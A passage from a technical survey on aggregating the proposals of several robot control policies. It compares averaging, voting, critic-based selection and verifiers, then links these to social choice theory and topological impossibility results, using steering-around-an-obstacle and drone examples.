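*Composable energy policies for reactive motion generation and reinforcement learning* (Urain, Li et al., 2022) addresses this by allowing scores of any shape. The method represents each objective, such as reaching a target or avoiding an obstacle, as a probability distribution over actions. It multiplies the distributions, or equivalently adds their logarithms, and looks for the action with the highest product. An action that is very unlikely under one objective gets a low product even if it is likely under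 the others. If all the distributions are normal, the method reduces to a weighted average of the preferred actions.

Adding an obstacle score of −10 inside the pit to the five squared-distance scores moves the best action only to −0.30. This is the same poor result as applying a safety filter after averaging. The actors' combined scores are still highest in the middle, and the obstacle score excludes only part of it. Urain and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly solve conflicts between policies, although richer distributions reduced these conflicts in their experiments.

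DAMN has the same weakness. Its goal-seeking, road-following and remote-control behaviours each express their preferences as a single bump around one desired turn. In one illustration, a behaviour that preferred a curvature of 0.040 and another that preferred 0 produced a command of 0.033. This compromise is fine on open ground, but wide bumps can merge over an obstacle, as kernels do in the previous section. To prevent this, DAMN needs a behaviour that evaluates each arc for collisions.

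Searching for the highest-scoring action can also produce a compromise. Urain and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which typically samples candidates from a normal distribution, refits the distribution to the best ones and repeats. If half of the best candidates are on the left and half on the right, the mean of the refitted distribution lies between them. Executing the best candidate found, rather than the mean, avoids this midpoint.

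### Actors propose and critics choose

In reinforcement learning, the critic can score the candidate actions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Run with Actor-Critic Ensemble*, used critics this way to win second place in a competition to make a simulated skeleton run over obstacles. A fast-running skeleton trips easily and almost never recovers once it loses its balance. They found that the critic usually gave low scores to the actions that led to falls, but a system with only one actor had no other action to execute.

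They trained ten actors separately, each with its own critic, and let a critic choose among the ten proposals at every step. In a second version, all ten critics scored each proposal and the system used their average score. The results over 100 tests each were:

| Actors | Critics | Average reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 32.1 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 37.8 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 39.3 | 4 |

The drop from 25 falls to 7 is far too large to be due to chance, but the further drop to 4 could be. Averaging suits the critics better than the actors because the critics all estimate the same quantity, the value of a given action.

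Huang and colleagues did not test the average of the ten actions, so their experiment does not show that choosing beats averaging. The ED2 study compared the two on other simulated robots, and averaging did better than the critics' choice on the standard walking tasks. One plausible reason is that choosing helps most when a single proposal can be disastrous, and averaging when all the proposals are sound and differ by small errors.

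Huang and colleagues also found that actors trained with different settings made a better ensemble than actors saved at different points of the same training run. Variety makes averaging risky, but it helps a system that selects one action, because only one candidate has to be good.

A year earlier, *Terrain-Adaptive Locomotion Skills Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Peng, Berseth and van de Panne, had used a simpler rule for simulated animals. Its *mixture of actor-critic experts* has three actors, each with a critic that estimates the value of that actor's action only. At the start of each leap, the system runs the actor whose critic gives the highest estimate. To encourage the actors to specialise, Peng and colleagues started one from a fast run, one from a slow run and one from a large jump. Averaging a run and a jump might well produce a leap too short to carry a simulated dog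 across a gap.

They measured the mean distance a simulated dog covered before it fell, over 250 runs:

| Terrain | Three actor-critic pairs | One actor | Choice among eight fixed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps, steps and walls | 2,094 m | 1,095 m | 194 m |
| The same with slopes | 1,364 m | 739 m | 110 m |
| Narrow gaps | 176 m | 38 m | 74 m |

More actors did not always help. Two or three pairs learned best, and six did worse because each attempt trains only one pair, so six pairs have to split the same amount of experience.

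### Verifiers for robot policies

A policy that samples action chunks can also supply the candidates, and a separate *verifier* can score them. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained such a verifier for π0.5 without changing the policy. They ran the policy 100 times on each simulated task and recorded which runs succeeded. They then trained a small network to predict success from the current camera images, the recent history and the next eight actions. When the robot runs, the policy samples two chunks, and the robot executes the first eight actions of the higher-scoring one.

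On four simulated tasks, with 600 runs per method except for GPT-5, the results included:

| Method | Success | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 78.8% | 681 ms |
| Two samples, random choice | 77.5% | 692 ms |
| Two samples, verifier without history | 80.3% | 716 ms |
| Two samples, verifier with history | 82.3% | 718 ms |

If the runs are independent, chance could produce the 3.5-point gap between the full verifier and one sample. The real-robot result is stronger. In 150 attempts per method across three tasks, the verifier raised the success rate from 44.7% to 67.3%. The largest improvement was in putting a soft toy on a plate, from 64% to 94%. In some of the runs that Hsieh and colleagues inspected, the original policy closed the gripper before reaching the toy, while with the verifier the arm kept moving towards it. This was a better choice of timing within a single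 plan, so the experiment shows that scoring helps but not how often it resolves a left-or-right conflict.

They also tried two general-purpose models, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, as judges. Neither had a higher success rate than the small verifier, although both models received less detailed information and GPT-5 had only 60 runs. Including network delays, the median decision took 7.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra and 27.7 seconds with GPT-5. The real robot carries out eight actions in about half a second, so with either judge the arm would spend most of its time waiting.

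### Overrated actions

A learned critic is least reliable for actions unlike those in its training data. Suppose a critic has been trained only on cars that passed the obstacle safely, with steering values near −0.5 and +0.5. Because its data include no crashes, it may give high scores to actions between those two groups. A system that searches every possible steering angle for the highest score could then choose the midpoint. Scoring only the actors' proposals prevents this because the midpoint is not among them. Adding the mean as a candidate, as suggested earlier, is safe only if the critic has data on actions between the groups.

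Choosing the maximum makes these errors matter more. If ten candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score is on average 0.15 too high. This does no harm when the candidates are equally good, but if the errors are larger for unfamiliar actions, those actions are chosen more often than they should be.

More candidates can therefore make the result worse. Suppose 20% of a policy's samples are bad. The critic gives most of these a low score, but rates a few of them, 1% of all samples, above every good action. The system fails if it draws at least one of the overrated actions, or if all its candidates are bad:

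| Candidates | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |

Three candidates work best here. The first few give the critic an alternative to an obviously bad action, while later ones mostly make it more likely to pick an action it has scored too highly. Hsieh and colleagues tested only two candidates, so their results do not show how many would be best for their verifier.

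An actor's own critic is particularly unreliable for scoring that actor's actions if the actor has learned to propose actions that the critic overrates. Using scores from the other actors' critics reduces the problem if those critics don't share the error. Hsieh and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training on real outcomes of the policy's own samples, but their labels are coarse because every action in a failed run counts as a failure, including the good ones before the mistake.

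Peng and colleagues judged their simulated animals by how far they travelled instead of by the critics' estimates, because those estimates can become inflated over time. In a test on unfamiliar terrain, a dog trained on gaps, steps and walls covered 80 metres once slopes were added, compared with 1,364 metres for one trained with slopes. Neither the actors nor the critics of the first dog had been trained on slopes, so the result does not show how much of the shortfall came from bad choices among the actors' proposed actions.

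### Scores on different scales

The scores also have to be comparable. Suppose each steering actor reports only its own critic's score, and actor 1's critic overrates everything by 0.2. Actor 1's proposal then gets 1.10 and wins, although it is the worst of the five. If a faulty actor proposes steering straight ahead and its own critic scores that action 5, the car crashes.

Having every critic score every candidate is safer. If one critic adds 0.2 to all its scores, the choice doesn't change, because every candidate gains the same amount. If the faulty critic gives going straight ahead a 5 and four sound critics each give it −10, the average is −7 and the system rejects it. A critic whose scores are ten times as large as the others' would still dominate the sum. Limiting votes to between −1 and +1, as DAMN does, prevents that but also limits how strongly a critic can oppose a crash.

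Kaminka's slides include a small example of how much the relative scale matters. Two modules score four headings, and the system adds the scores after multiplying each module's by a weight:

| Heading | Avoid obstacle | Seek goal | Equal weights | Avoid × 2, seek × 0.5 | Avoid × 0.5, seek × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20° | −20 | +25 | +5 | −27.5 | **+40** |
| 20° | −10 | +5 | −5 | −17.5 | +5 |
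| 30° | +30 | +10 | **+40** | +65 | +35 |
| 160° | +60 | −30 | +30 | **+105** | −30 |

With equal weights, the robot takes 30°, the only heading that both modules score above zero. With either of the other weightings, it takes a heading that one module scores lowest. Kaminka deliberately changes the weights depending on whether an obstacle is close, but two critics trained on differently scaled rewards would have the same effect by accident.

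### When to vote without scores

Voting is safer when the scorer was trained on few actions like the candidates but most of the actors are likely to be right. This may be the case for a robot on a new kind of terrain if its actors learned from varied demonstrations and its critic from a narrower set. Voting also avoids the problem of scale, since each actor gets one vote however confident it is. When the actors share an error or few of them propose the correct action, voting is no longer safer, and even a rough scorer may do better.

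A designer can also use a scorer only for large differences, which it is likely to get right. The system first removes every candidate with a very low score and then holds a vote among the rest. In the running example with a faulty actor at +0.05, the scorer would only have to give a crash a very low score for the system to remove that proposal. The remaining four split evenly between left and right, so the system can pick either side.

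## Mean, median and plurality as rules of social choice

Social choice theory studies rules that turn several people's preferences into one decision. An aggregation rule does the same for several actors, so a theorem about elections applies to it if the actors' preferences meet the theorem's conditions. The best-known theorems favouring a central choice assume that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. This assumption fails when an obstacle is in the middle of the road, because an actor that prefers to pass on the left would rather pass on the right than drive straight into the obstacle.

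### The steering example as an election

The five steering actors can be seen as voters, with "left", "right" and "straight" as the candidates. Actors 1, 2 and 3 rank left first and right second, while actors 4 and 5 rank right first and left second. All five rank straight last because it hits the obstacle.

Left beats right by three votes to two, and both beat straight by five to nil. Left is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other one in a pairwise vote, and straight loses every pairwise vote. Common rules give these results:

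| Rule | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Left, 3 to 2 |
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | Left 8, right 7, straight 0 |
| Random ballot | First choice of one actor drawn at random | Left 60%, right 40% |
| Mean of the steering values | −0.10 | Straight |

*On the robustness of majority rule* (2008) lists three basic requirements that majority rule and the Borda count both satisfy. Anonymity means that the rule treats all voters alike, and neutrality means that it treats all candidates alike. The Pareto condition rules out choosing a candidate if every voter prefers the same other candidate.

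The unweighted mean satisfies only anonymity. Swapping "left" and "straight" on every ballot shows that it is not neutral. After the swap, actors 1, 2 and 3 steer at 0, while actors 4 and 5 still steer at +0.50 and +0.55, so the mean is +0.21 and the car hits the obstacle again. A neutral rule that chose straight before the swap would choose left after it. The mean also breaks the Pareto condition, because it chose straight on the original ballots even though all five actors preferred both left and right.

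### Why the mean breaks the Pareto condition

The mean depends only on the actors' first choices, so it is the same whether they consider driving straight ahead fatal or almost as good as those choices.

Plurality and the median also use only first choices, but they are safer because they return one of those choices, at least when the number of actors is odd. If the car executes actor 2's favourite action, actor 2 would not prefer any other action, so no alternative can be better for everyone.

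Conversely, a rule that uses only the proposals can break the Pareto condition if it ever returns an action that nobody proposed, because it would return the same action even if every actor ranked that action last. Such a rule therefore satisfies the condition for all possible preferences exactly when it always returns a proposal. Drawing one actor at random, the density rule and the medoid all do this. Averaging within a cluster does not, so it can break the condition, but it does harm only if a region of bad actions is narrow enough to fit inside the cluster.

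If preferences depend only on straight-line distance, no alternative to the mean is better for everyone. Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019), in *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*, study voters who each have an ideal point and prefer whichever option is nearer to it. The options for which no alternative is better for everyone then form the *convex hull* of the ideal points, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The mean always lies in this set. For the five actors on an empty road, the hull is the interval from −0.60 to +0.55. Moving right from −0.10 takes the car further from actor 1's favourite, and moving left takes it further from actor 5's.

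With the obstacle in place, an actor no longer always prefers the action closer to its own proposal. Actor 1 prefers steering at +0.50 to steering at −0.10, even though +0.50 is 1.10 from its proposal and −0.10 is only 0.50 away.

### The median voter theorem

A voter has *single-peaked* preferences over a line if they have one best point and like options less the further they lie from it on either side. For a single number such as steering, this is essentially the earlier quasi-concavity condition, applied to each voter separately.

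The economist Duncan Black published the main theorem about voters with single-peaked preferences along the same line in 1948. If the number of voters is odd, the median of their favourites beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Vlek (2009) sets out the proof in *Duncan Black*.

Suppose the road is empty and each actor's favourite action is its own proposal, so the median favourite is −0.45. Actors 3, 4 and 5 vote for −0.45 over any option further left, because it is closer to their own proposals, and actors 1, 2 and 3 vote for it over any option further right for the same reason. The median therefore gets at least three of the five votes against any other option, and it beats the mean of −0.10 by three to two.

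When the number of voters is even, the two middle favourites can tie, and in Black's scheme a chair then picks one. When actor 3 drops out, picking one of the two middle favourites avoids the crash that averaging them causes.

The obstacle gives each actor's preferences a second peak. Actor 1 ranks options lower as the steering moves from −0.60 towards the pit, then higher again on the far side, so Black's theorem no longer guarantees anything about the median. If actor 3 is faulty and proposes +0.05, that proposal is the median, but it loses to each of the other four proposals by four votes to one. It satisfies the Pareto condition only because the faulty actor ranks it first.

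Black's set-up, as quoted in *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*, needs only an ordering of the options that makes everyone's preferences single-peaked, so the line need not be physical. For the three labels, the order straight, left, right works. Actors 1, 2 and 3 like left best, while actors 4 and 5 like right best, then left, then straight. The median favourite is left, which is the Condorcet winner. But a designer who uses this order treats the actions as labels and gives up the steering axis and its midpoints.

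With three plans, there may be no suitable order at all. Suppose the car can also brake, and three actors have these rankings:

- left, right, brake;
- right, brake, left;
- brake, left, right.

Left beats right, right beats brake and brake beats left, each by two votes to one. No option beats both of the others, so a majority would always vote to replace whatever plan the car had chosen. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. Here each option is last for someone, so no ordering of the options makes these preferences single-peaked. Black considered the absence of a winner "by no means exceptional" when preferences are not single-peaked.

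### Rules that voters cannot game

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences. The mean is easy to manipulate. On the empty road, actor 5 prefers to steer at +0.55, but the mean is −0.10. If it reports +1 instead, the mean rises to −0.01, which is closer to +0.55. The same exaggeration doesn't change the median, and reporting a value below −0.45 can only move the median further from +0.55.

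Trained actors do not usually misreport the action they prefer, but a person in shared control might. If the machine steers at 0 and the driver wants +0.4, an equal blend gives +0.2. A driver who has learned this can turn the wheel to +0.8 and get +0.4. Exaggerating like this becomes dangerous when the machine's command changes suddenly. An actor that learns from the result of the averaged action could also learn to exaggerate.

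If voters may have any ranking of three or more possible outcomes, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out every deterministic strategy-proof method except dictatorship. Single-peaked preferences avoid this impossibility. In 1980 Hervé Moulin characterised the strategy-proof rules for such preferences when each voter reports only a favourite. With n voters, any of these rules that treats all voters alike and always satisfies the Pareto condition must return the median of the n reported favourites and n − 1 fixed votes, which the designer chooses in advance. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call these fixed votes *phantom voters*.

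With five actors there are four phantoms. Their positions give the designer a whole family of rules:

| Four phantom votes | Executed steering |
|---|---|
| Two at −1 and two at +1 | −0.45, the ordinary median |
| All at −1 | −0.60, the leftmost proposal |
| All at +1 | +0.55, the rightmost proposal |
| All at 0 | 0 |

Under the last rule, the vehicle drives straight ahead unless all the actors prefer the same side. The rule satisfies all of Moulin's requirements on an empty road, but on the blocked road it causes a crash that all five actors prefer to avoid. Strategy-proofness therefore does not prevent a harmful compromise when preferences have two peaks.

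*Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) discusses a second kind of preference that avoids the impossibility. A voter with *single-dipped* preferences has one worst point and likes options more the further they lie from it. If the car could steer only between −0.5 and +0.5, the obstacle would make every actor's preferences nearly single-dipped. Each actor would prefer one of the two ends, and a majority vote would choose between them. Over the full steering range, the value rises to a peak on each side and then falls again, so the preferences are neither single-peaked nor single-dipped.

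### The mean voter theorem

A theorem also supports the mean for decisions with several dimensions, where every option usually loses a majority vote to some other option. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which the mean voter's favourite outcome is unbeatable under a 64% majority rule, meaning that a challenger may win a simple majority against it but never more than 64% of the votes.

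One condition in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) is that the voters' favourites come from a σ-concave distribution with a compact and convex support. This means that the favourites fill a bounded region without gaps, and their density has a single hump. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) had defined social consensus by such restrictions, together with one on individual preferences.

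The 64% figure comes from a geometric argument. If each voter prefers the nearer option, a straight cut separates the voters who prefer the mean from those who prefer a challenger. When the density of voters has a suitable single hump, the side containing the mean holds at least 1/e of them, or about 36.8%, so the challenger can win at most 63.2%.

The gap between two clusters violates the condition. Suppose 70% of actors want to steer at −0.5 and 30% at +0.5, so the mean is −0.20. Even on an empty road, 70% of actors prefer −0.5 to the mean. With the obstacle in place, all of them do.

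The bound can also fail when no cluster has a majority. Crès and Ünver describe an example, published by Greenberg in 1979, in which voters are at the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three voters. Whatever point the group chooses inside the triangle, two of the three voters, a 67% majority, prefer some other point.

The theorem also averages the voters' preferences, which is different from averaging their favourite actions. Suppose actor i scores an action u as Q(u) − (u − aᵢ)², where Q(u) accounts for the obstacle and aᵢ is the actor's habitual steering. If the five values of aᵢ are those in the running example, the average actor's habitual steering is −0.10. But its favourite action is −0.50, which scores 0.84, compared with 0.64 for +0.50 and −10 for −0.10.

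The same action has the highest total rating, because the five ratings add up to five times the average actor's rating minus a constant. A scoring rule would therefore choose the mean voter's favourite in this example. The obstacle does harm if each actor first reduces its preferences to one number and the system averages those numbers, but not if the system averages the ratings and then looks for the best action.

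### Majorities on the parts of an action

Taking the median of each component of an action amounts to holding a separate majority vote on each component. In the earlier gripper example, the proposals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so 0 wins every vote by two to one and the gripper stays still.

In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) analyse the same pattern in politics. Suppose three people vote for a president, a senator and a representative. Each votes Republican for a different office and Democratic for the other two. Democrats win every office by two votes to one, although nobody voted for three Democrats. If 0 stands for a Democrat and 1 for a Republican, the three ballots are the same as the gripper's three proposals.

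Brams and colleagues give a starker example of the paradox with 13 voters, in which the winning combination is the only one of the eight that nobody chose. They also prove that if voters cannot abstain, the full paradox needs at least three offices; with two, the winning combination can come third out of four but never last.

Brams and colleagues found a real case in the ballots of about 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters, who voted on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. No voter was on the winning side of all 28. They acknowledge that this is not surprising, because 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers.

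On three of the propositions, all about environmental bonds, the winning combination was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6% of voters had chosen. 26% had voted yes on all three, and 25% had voted no on all three. Much of the electorate formed two clusters, and voting on each proposition separately produced a mixed policy that neither had voted for.

Whether the gripper's median action is bad depends on how the actors rank actions that they did not propose. Two measures of distance give opposite answers:

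| Executed action | Straight-line distance from each proposal | Sum of the differences in each number |
|---|---|---|
| Median, (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.82 | 1.33 |

If the actors want the smallest straight-line distance, all three prefer the mean, so the median violates the Pareto condition. If they want the smallest sum of differences, all three prefer the median, so the mean violates the condition. If the gripper must move a full 1 cm to avoid an obstacle, the mean and median are both useless, and any of the three proposals would be better.

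The median also depends on the choice of axes. The economist Shi finds that when a group votes separately on each dimension of a decision, voting on suitably rotated axes can make the voters better off. If their preferences come from identical distributions, it is often better to vote first on the total and then on the differences.

For the gripper, the total movement is 1 in all three proposals, so a vote on the total rules out staying still. The other two perpendicular axes can be chosen so that one measures the difference between the first and second numbers, and the other measures the difference between their average and the third. The median is then (½, ½, 0), a diagonal movement forwards and to the left. The median of the same three proposals therefore depends on the coordinate frame, while the mean is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in every frame.

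Brams and colleagues discuss letting people vote for whole combinations instead of for each office separately. The equivalent for a robot is to vote on complete actions, which is how the density rule and the medoid work. The three gripper proposals then tie, and the system can pick any one of them.

### Plurality and vote splitting

Binning is plurality voting with the bins as candidates. It shares plurality's best-known weakness, *vote splitting*, in which similar candidates divide their supporters and a less popular candidate wins.

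Suppose the designer divides the steering range into 23 equal bins. Actors 1, 2 and 3 prefer left, but their actions fall into three different bins, which get one vote each. Actors 4 and 5 prefer right, and their actions fall into the same bin, which wins with two votes. In a direct vote between that bin and actor 2's bin, actor 2's bin would win by three to two.

This weakness comes from using only first choices. Actor 1's vote for −0.60 does not count towards −0.50, even though actor 1 strongly prefers −0.50 to passing on the right. Two similar parties in a human election can agree to put up one candidate, but steering actors cannot, and in a continuous range almost every proposal competes with similar ones.

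If the actors rank all the bins, a pairwise vote can recover the majority for the left. This takes more computation, because each actor has to judge actions other than its own. The density rule gets a similar result with less computation by assuming that an actor also partly supports actions close to its proposal. That assumption is reasonable only while the kernel is narrow enough to keep the two clusters apart.

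### Q-learning ensembles as elections

Machine learning researchers have already made the link to voting for systems that choose from a finite list of actions. In *Q-learning*, the system learns a value for every action on the list and usually takes the one with the highest value. Chourasia and Singla (2019), in *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory*, treat each member of a Q-learning ensemble as a voter, the actions as candidates and the member's estimated values as its ballot. They prove that several existing ensemble methods are then identical to known voting rules:

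| Voting rule | Ensemble method |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Each member votes for its highest-valued action |
| Borda count | The system adds up the members' rankings |
| Sum of utilities | The system averages the members' estimated values |
| Random ballot, one draw per episode | *Bootstrapped Q-learning*, in which one member controls each episode |

They call the third rule "majority judgment", a name that usually refers to a method based on median grades. Unlike plurality, a sum of utilities can overrule a majority. If three members value left at 1.0 and right at 0.9, while two value left at 0.5 and right at 1.0, right wins by 4.7 to 4.0.

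Chourasia and Singla also turned further voting rules into new ensemble methods. The Chamberlin–Courant rule elects a small committee of actions so that each member of the ensemble ranks at least one of them highly. The system then draws one action from the committee at random. They compared the methods on grid-world puzzles in which an agent gets a reward only when it completes the task, with 48 training runs per method. The scores, out of a maximum of 1, included:

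| Puzzle | Average of values | Borda | Plurality | Random ballot | Chamberlin–Courant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door and key | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Six rooms | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Key corridor | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Obstructed maze | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The rules that give minorities some influence did best. Chourasia and Singla attribute this to better exploration, because an action that only a few members favour still gets tried. They tuned the committee sizes by hand, which may have favoured the Chamberlin–Courant rule, but the random ballot has no such setting and also did well.

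These scores do not show that averaging continuous actions is harmful. The agents choose from seven discrete actions, and the system averages values instead of actions, so it cannot produce a midpoint between two actions.

### Homing pigeons

Some animals combine compromise with choice. In a 2006 study, Dora Biro and colleagues released pairs of homing pigeons after each bird had learned its own route home. When the two routes were close together, the birds flew between them. When the routes were more than a critical distance apart, the birds either separated or both followed one bird's route. The researchers' model produced both compromise and leadership from the same simple rules of behaviour.

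This resembles the hybrid rule from the section on voting. But the birds' behaviour changed with the distance between the routes, so the switch is not evidence that they judged the middle route worse.

Freeman, Mann and colleagues (2010), in *Group decisions and individual differences*, examined which bird in a pair became the leader. The data came from 22 birds in 48 pairings, 35 of which stayed together all the way home. Freeman and colleagues measured how closely each bird had repeated its own route on its last five solo flights, using the stretches where it was most consistent. The more consistent bird led in 26 of the 35 pairs.

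Birds with more efficient routes were no more likely to lead, so the pairs avoided a compromise without reliably choosing the better route. A robot that gave control to its most consistent policy would have the same problem, because a policy can repeat a poor action precisely.

### When the actors share a goal

Voters often want different things, whereas the members of an ensemble usually share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. McMurray describes two corresponding views of elections. In one, voters have competing interests, and a central policy is good because it is never very far from what anyone wants. In the other, which dates to Condorcet in 1785, one of two options is objectively better and voters try to identify it.

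Condorcet's *jury theorem* concerns the second case. If each voter is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and almost certain to be when the group is large. If each actor is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 84% of the time, and among 25, 98%. As with averaging, shared errors reduce the gain.

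The two views can recommend different actions. On the empty road, the median of −0.45 beats the mean in a majority vote. If the proposals are wishes, that is a reason to choose the median. But if the actors are all trying to find the best steering, and the value is 1 − u² as before, the median is worth 0.80 and the mean 0.99, so a majority of the actors would vote for the worse action.

On the blocked road, left and right are equally good, so the jury theorem's assumption of a single right answer doesn't hold. A vote is still useful because it picks one of them.

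A shared goal also changes which requirements matter. Fairness no longer requires anonymity, so a designer who knows that one actor is more accurate should give that actor more weight. Strategy-proofness matters less too, because actors with the same goal gain nothing by misleading one another. Both requirements still matter in shared control, where the person's wishes count for their own sake.

The Pareto condition matters in either case. If all five actors rank driving straight ahead last, a system should do it only if it has evidence that all five are wrong, and the mean of their steering values contains no such evidence. Another sensor might provide it. For example, a faulty shared camera might show an obstacle that isn't there, and a working distance sensor could reveal the mistake.

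## Why no continuous rule can always go round an obstacle

The mean changes smoothly with the actors' proposals but can steer into the obstacle. A vote avoids the obstacle, but one actor changing its proposal can flip the result from left to right. If the set of safe actions has a hole in it, no rule can always choose a safe action and change smoothly while also treating all actors alike and following them whenever they agree.

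### Three demands on a rule

Suppose each of n actors proposes one action from a set X of safe actions, and the rule returns one action, which must also belong to X. Lauwers (1999), in *Topological social choice*, a survey of the field, sets out three demands on such a rule:

- **Continuity:** small changes in the proposals cause only small changes in the executed action.
- **Anonymity:** as in the previous section, the rule treats all actors alike.
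- **Unanimity:** if all actors propose the same action, the rule returns that action.

Unanimity is weaker than the Pareto condition, since it applies only when the proposals are identical.

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky introduced this approach. In *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences* (1980), she traced part of the paradox of social choice to the shape of the set of possible preferences. In her model, a voter's preference can be a direction, such as more of one public good and less of another, and the directions in a plane form a circle. She proved that no rule meets all three demands if X is a circle or a sphere.

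### How ways round an obstacle form a circle

A car on a road can pass an obstacle only on the left or the right. A drone flying towards a balloon can also pass above it, below it or at any angle in between. These choices form a circle, like the positions on a clock face, with "above" at 12 o'clock and "right" at 3 o'clock. The centre of the clock face represents flying straight into the balloon.

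If one actor proposes passing above the obstacle and another proposes passing the same distance below, the mean of the two positions is the obstacle's centre. The drone can also pass further out, so the safe set is a plane with a round hole in it, and the theorem still applies because the hole remains.

### The winding proof

When one actor's proposal turns slowly clockwise through a full circle and the others stay fixed, the result moves without jumping, because the rule is continuous. The proposals end where they began, so the result does too, and it must have gone round a whole number of times. This number is the *winding number*, d. It is 1 if the result goes round once in the same direction as the proposal, 0 if it only moves to and fro, and −1 if it goes round once in the opposite direction.

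The proof for a circle takes four steps:

1. The number d is the same wherever the other actors' proposals are. Moving those proposals gradually could change d only gradually, and a whole number cannot change gradually.
2. By anonymity, every actor has the same d.
3. If the actors' proposals turn once round, one after another, the result turns nd times in all. It also turns nd times if they all turn together, because one schedule can change gradually into the other.
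4. If the proposals start at the same point and turn together, the actors agree throughout. By unanimity, the result turns exactly once.

Therefore nd = 1, which is impossible for a whole number d if there are two or more actors.

With two actors, d would have to be one half. We can see how this fails with a natural rule, in which the drone takes the midpoint of the shorter arc between the two proposals. Suppose one proposal stays at 12 o'clock while the other turns clockwise from there. The midpoint follows at half the speed and reaches 3 o'clock as the moving proposal reaches 6. Just after that, the shorter arc is on the other side, so the midpoint jumps to 9 o'clock, skipping half the circle. It then moves smoothly back to 12.

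Adding actors does not help. Candeal, Chichilnisky and Induráin (1994), in *Topological aggregation of preferences*, found the same problem for a continuum of voters.

### Giving up one demand

Lauwers gives rules for the circle that each lack just one of the three properties. A rule that always passes above the balloon lacks unanimity. A rule that takes the mean or median of headings in degrees lacks continuity, because of the jump from 360° to 0° described earlier.

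A rule for two actors can keep continuity and unanimity if it gives up anonymity. Draw the proposals as arrows p₁ and p₂ of length 1, and let D be the distance between their tips. The rule takes the direction of

D · p₁ + (2 − D) · p₂.

When the proposals are 60° apart, D is 1 and the result is halfway between them. At 90°, the result is three quarters of the way from actor 2's proposal to actor 1's, and when they are opposite, the result is actor 1's proposal. Actor 1's winding number is 1 and actor 2's is 0.

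Without anonymity, the equation in the proof becomes d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n = 1 for every continuous rule on a circle that respects agreement, so at least one actor has a winding number other than zero. As that actor's proposal goes round the circle, the result passes through every direction. The actor can therefore produce any result, whatever the others propose.

The methods from the earlier sections give up different things:

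| Method | What it gives up | Effect on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the positions | Safety of the result | Above and below average to the balloon's centre |
| Voting, or choosing the best-scoring proposal | Continuity | A small change can switch the drone from above to below |
| Fixed leader | Anonymity | The other actors have no influence |
| Fixed default | Unanimity | The drone passes above even if all actors propose left |
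| Lottery | A definite action | The same proposals can lead to different actions |

A lottery works because its output is a probability distribution over directions. If one of two actors shifts its proposal by 1°, half the probability moves by 1°, so the distribution changes smoothly. The distributions that give the balloon zero probability form a convex set even when the safe actions do not, so the mean of two such distributions also gives it zero probability. There is still a jump when the system draws a single action from the distribution, but not before.

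Voting can be continuous on a line, where the median of an odd number of proposals changes without jumps and returns any action that more than half the actors propose. Samaga (2018), in *On the homotopy type of choice spaces*, proves that such a continuous majority rule exists only if the set of actions has no holes, in a sense defined below. On a circle with three or more actors, winding numbers explain why. If all the other actors agree, turning one actor's proposal leaves the majority's choice unchanged, so every actor's winding number d is 0. Turning all the proposals together once should turn the result once, which requires the winding numbers to add up to 1, but they add up to 0.

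### Rules that no actor can game on a circle

A circle causes difficulties besides jumps. *Strategy-proof Location on a Network* (Schummer and Vohra, 2001) does not require continuity or anonymity. It studies people choosing a location on a network, where each person has a favourite point and prefers points closer to it. One example is a group choosing a meeting time around a clock face.

They prove that if the network is a single cycle, every strategy-proof rule that can return every point is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person's favourite always wins. On a short enough arc, such a rule has to act like one of the generalized medians from the previous section. The rules on neighbouring arcs must agree where the arcs overlap. Applying this requirement all the way round the cycle leaves only dictatorial rules.

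With the shorter-arc midpoint, an actor can gain by exaggerating. Suppose actor 1 wants 0° and actor 2 proposes 100°. If actor 1 reports 0°, the result is 50°. If it reports −60° instead, the result is 20°, which is closer to what it wants.

The others can have some influence in larger networks. If a road leads away from the cycle and the dictator's favourite point is on it, the group can use a median-like rule there, but the chosen point must lie between that favourite and the cycle. The result is also slightly weaker when the choice is restricted to separate points. *Mechanism Design on Discrete Lines and Cycles*, by Dokow, Feldman and colleagues, shows that on large cycles of such points, strategy-proof rules are close to dictatorial but everyone can affect the outcome.

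This matters mainly in shared control, for example when a pilot and an autopilot both choose how a drone passes the balloon. If the pilot may prefer any direction and every direction must remain possible, the incentive to exaggerate disappears only if one of them has full control.

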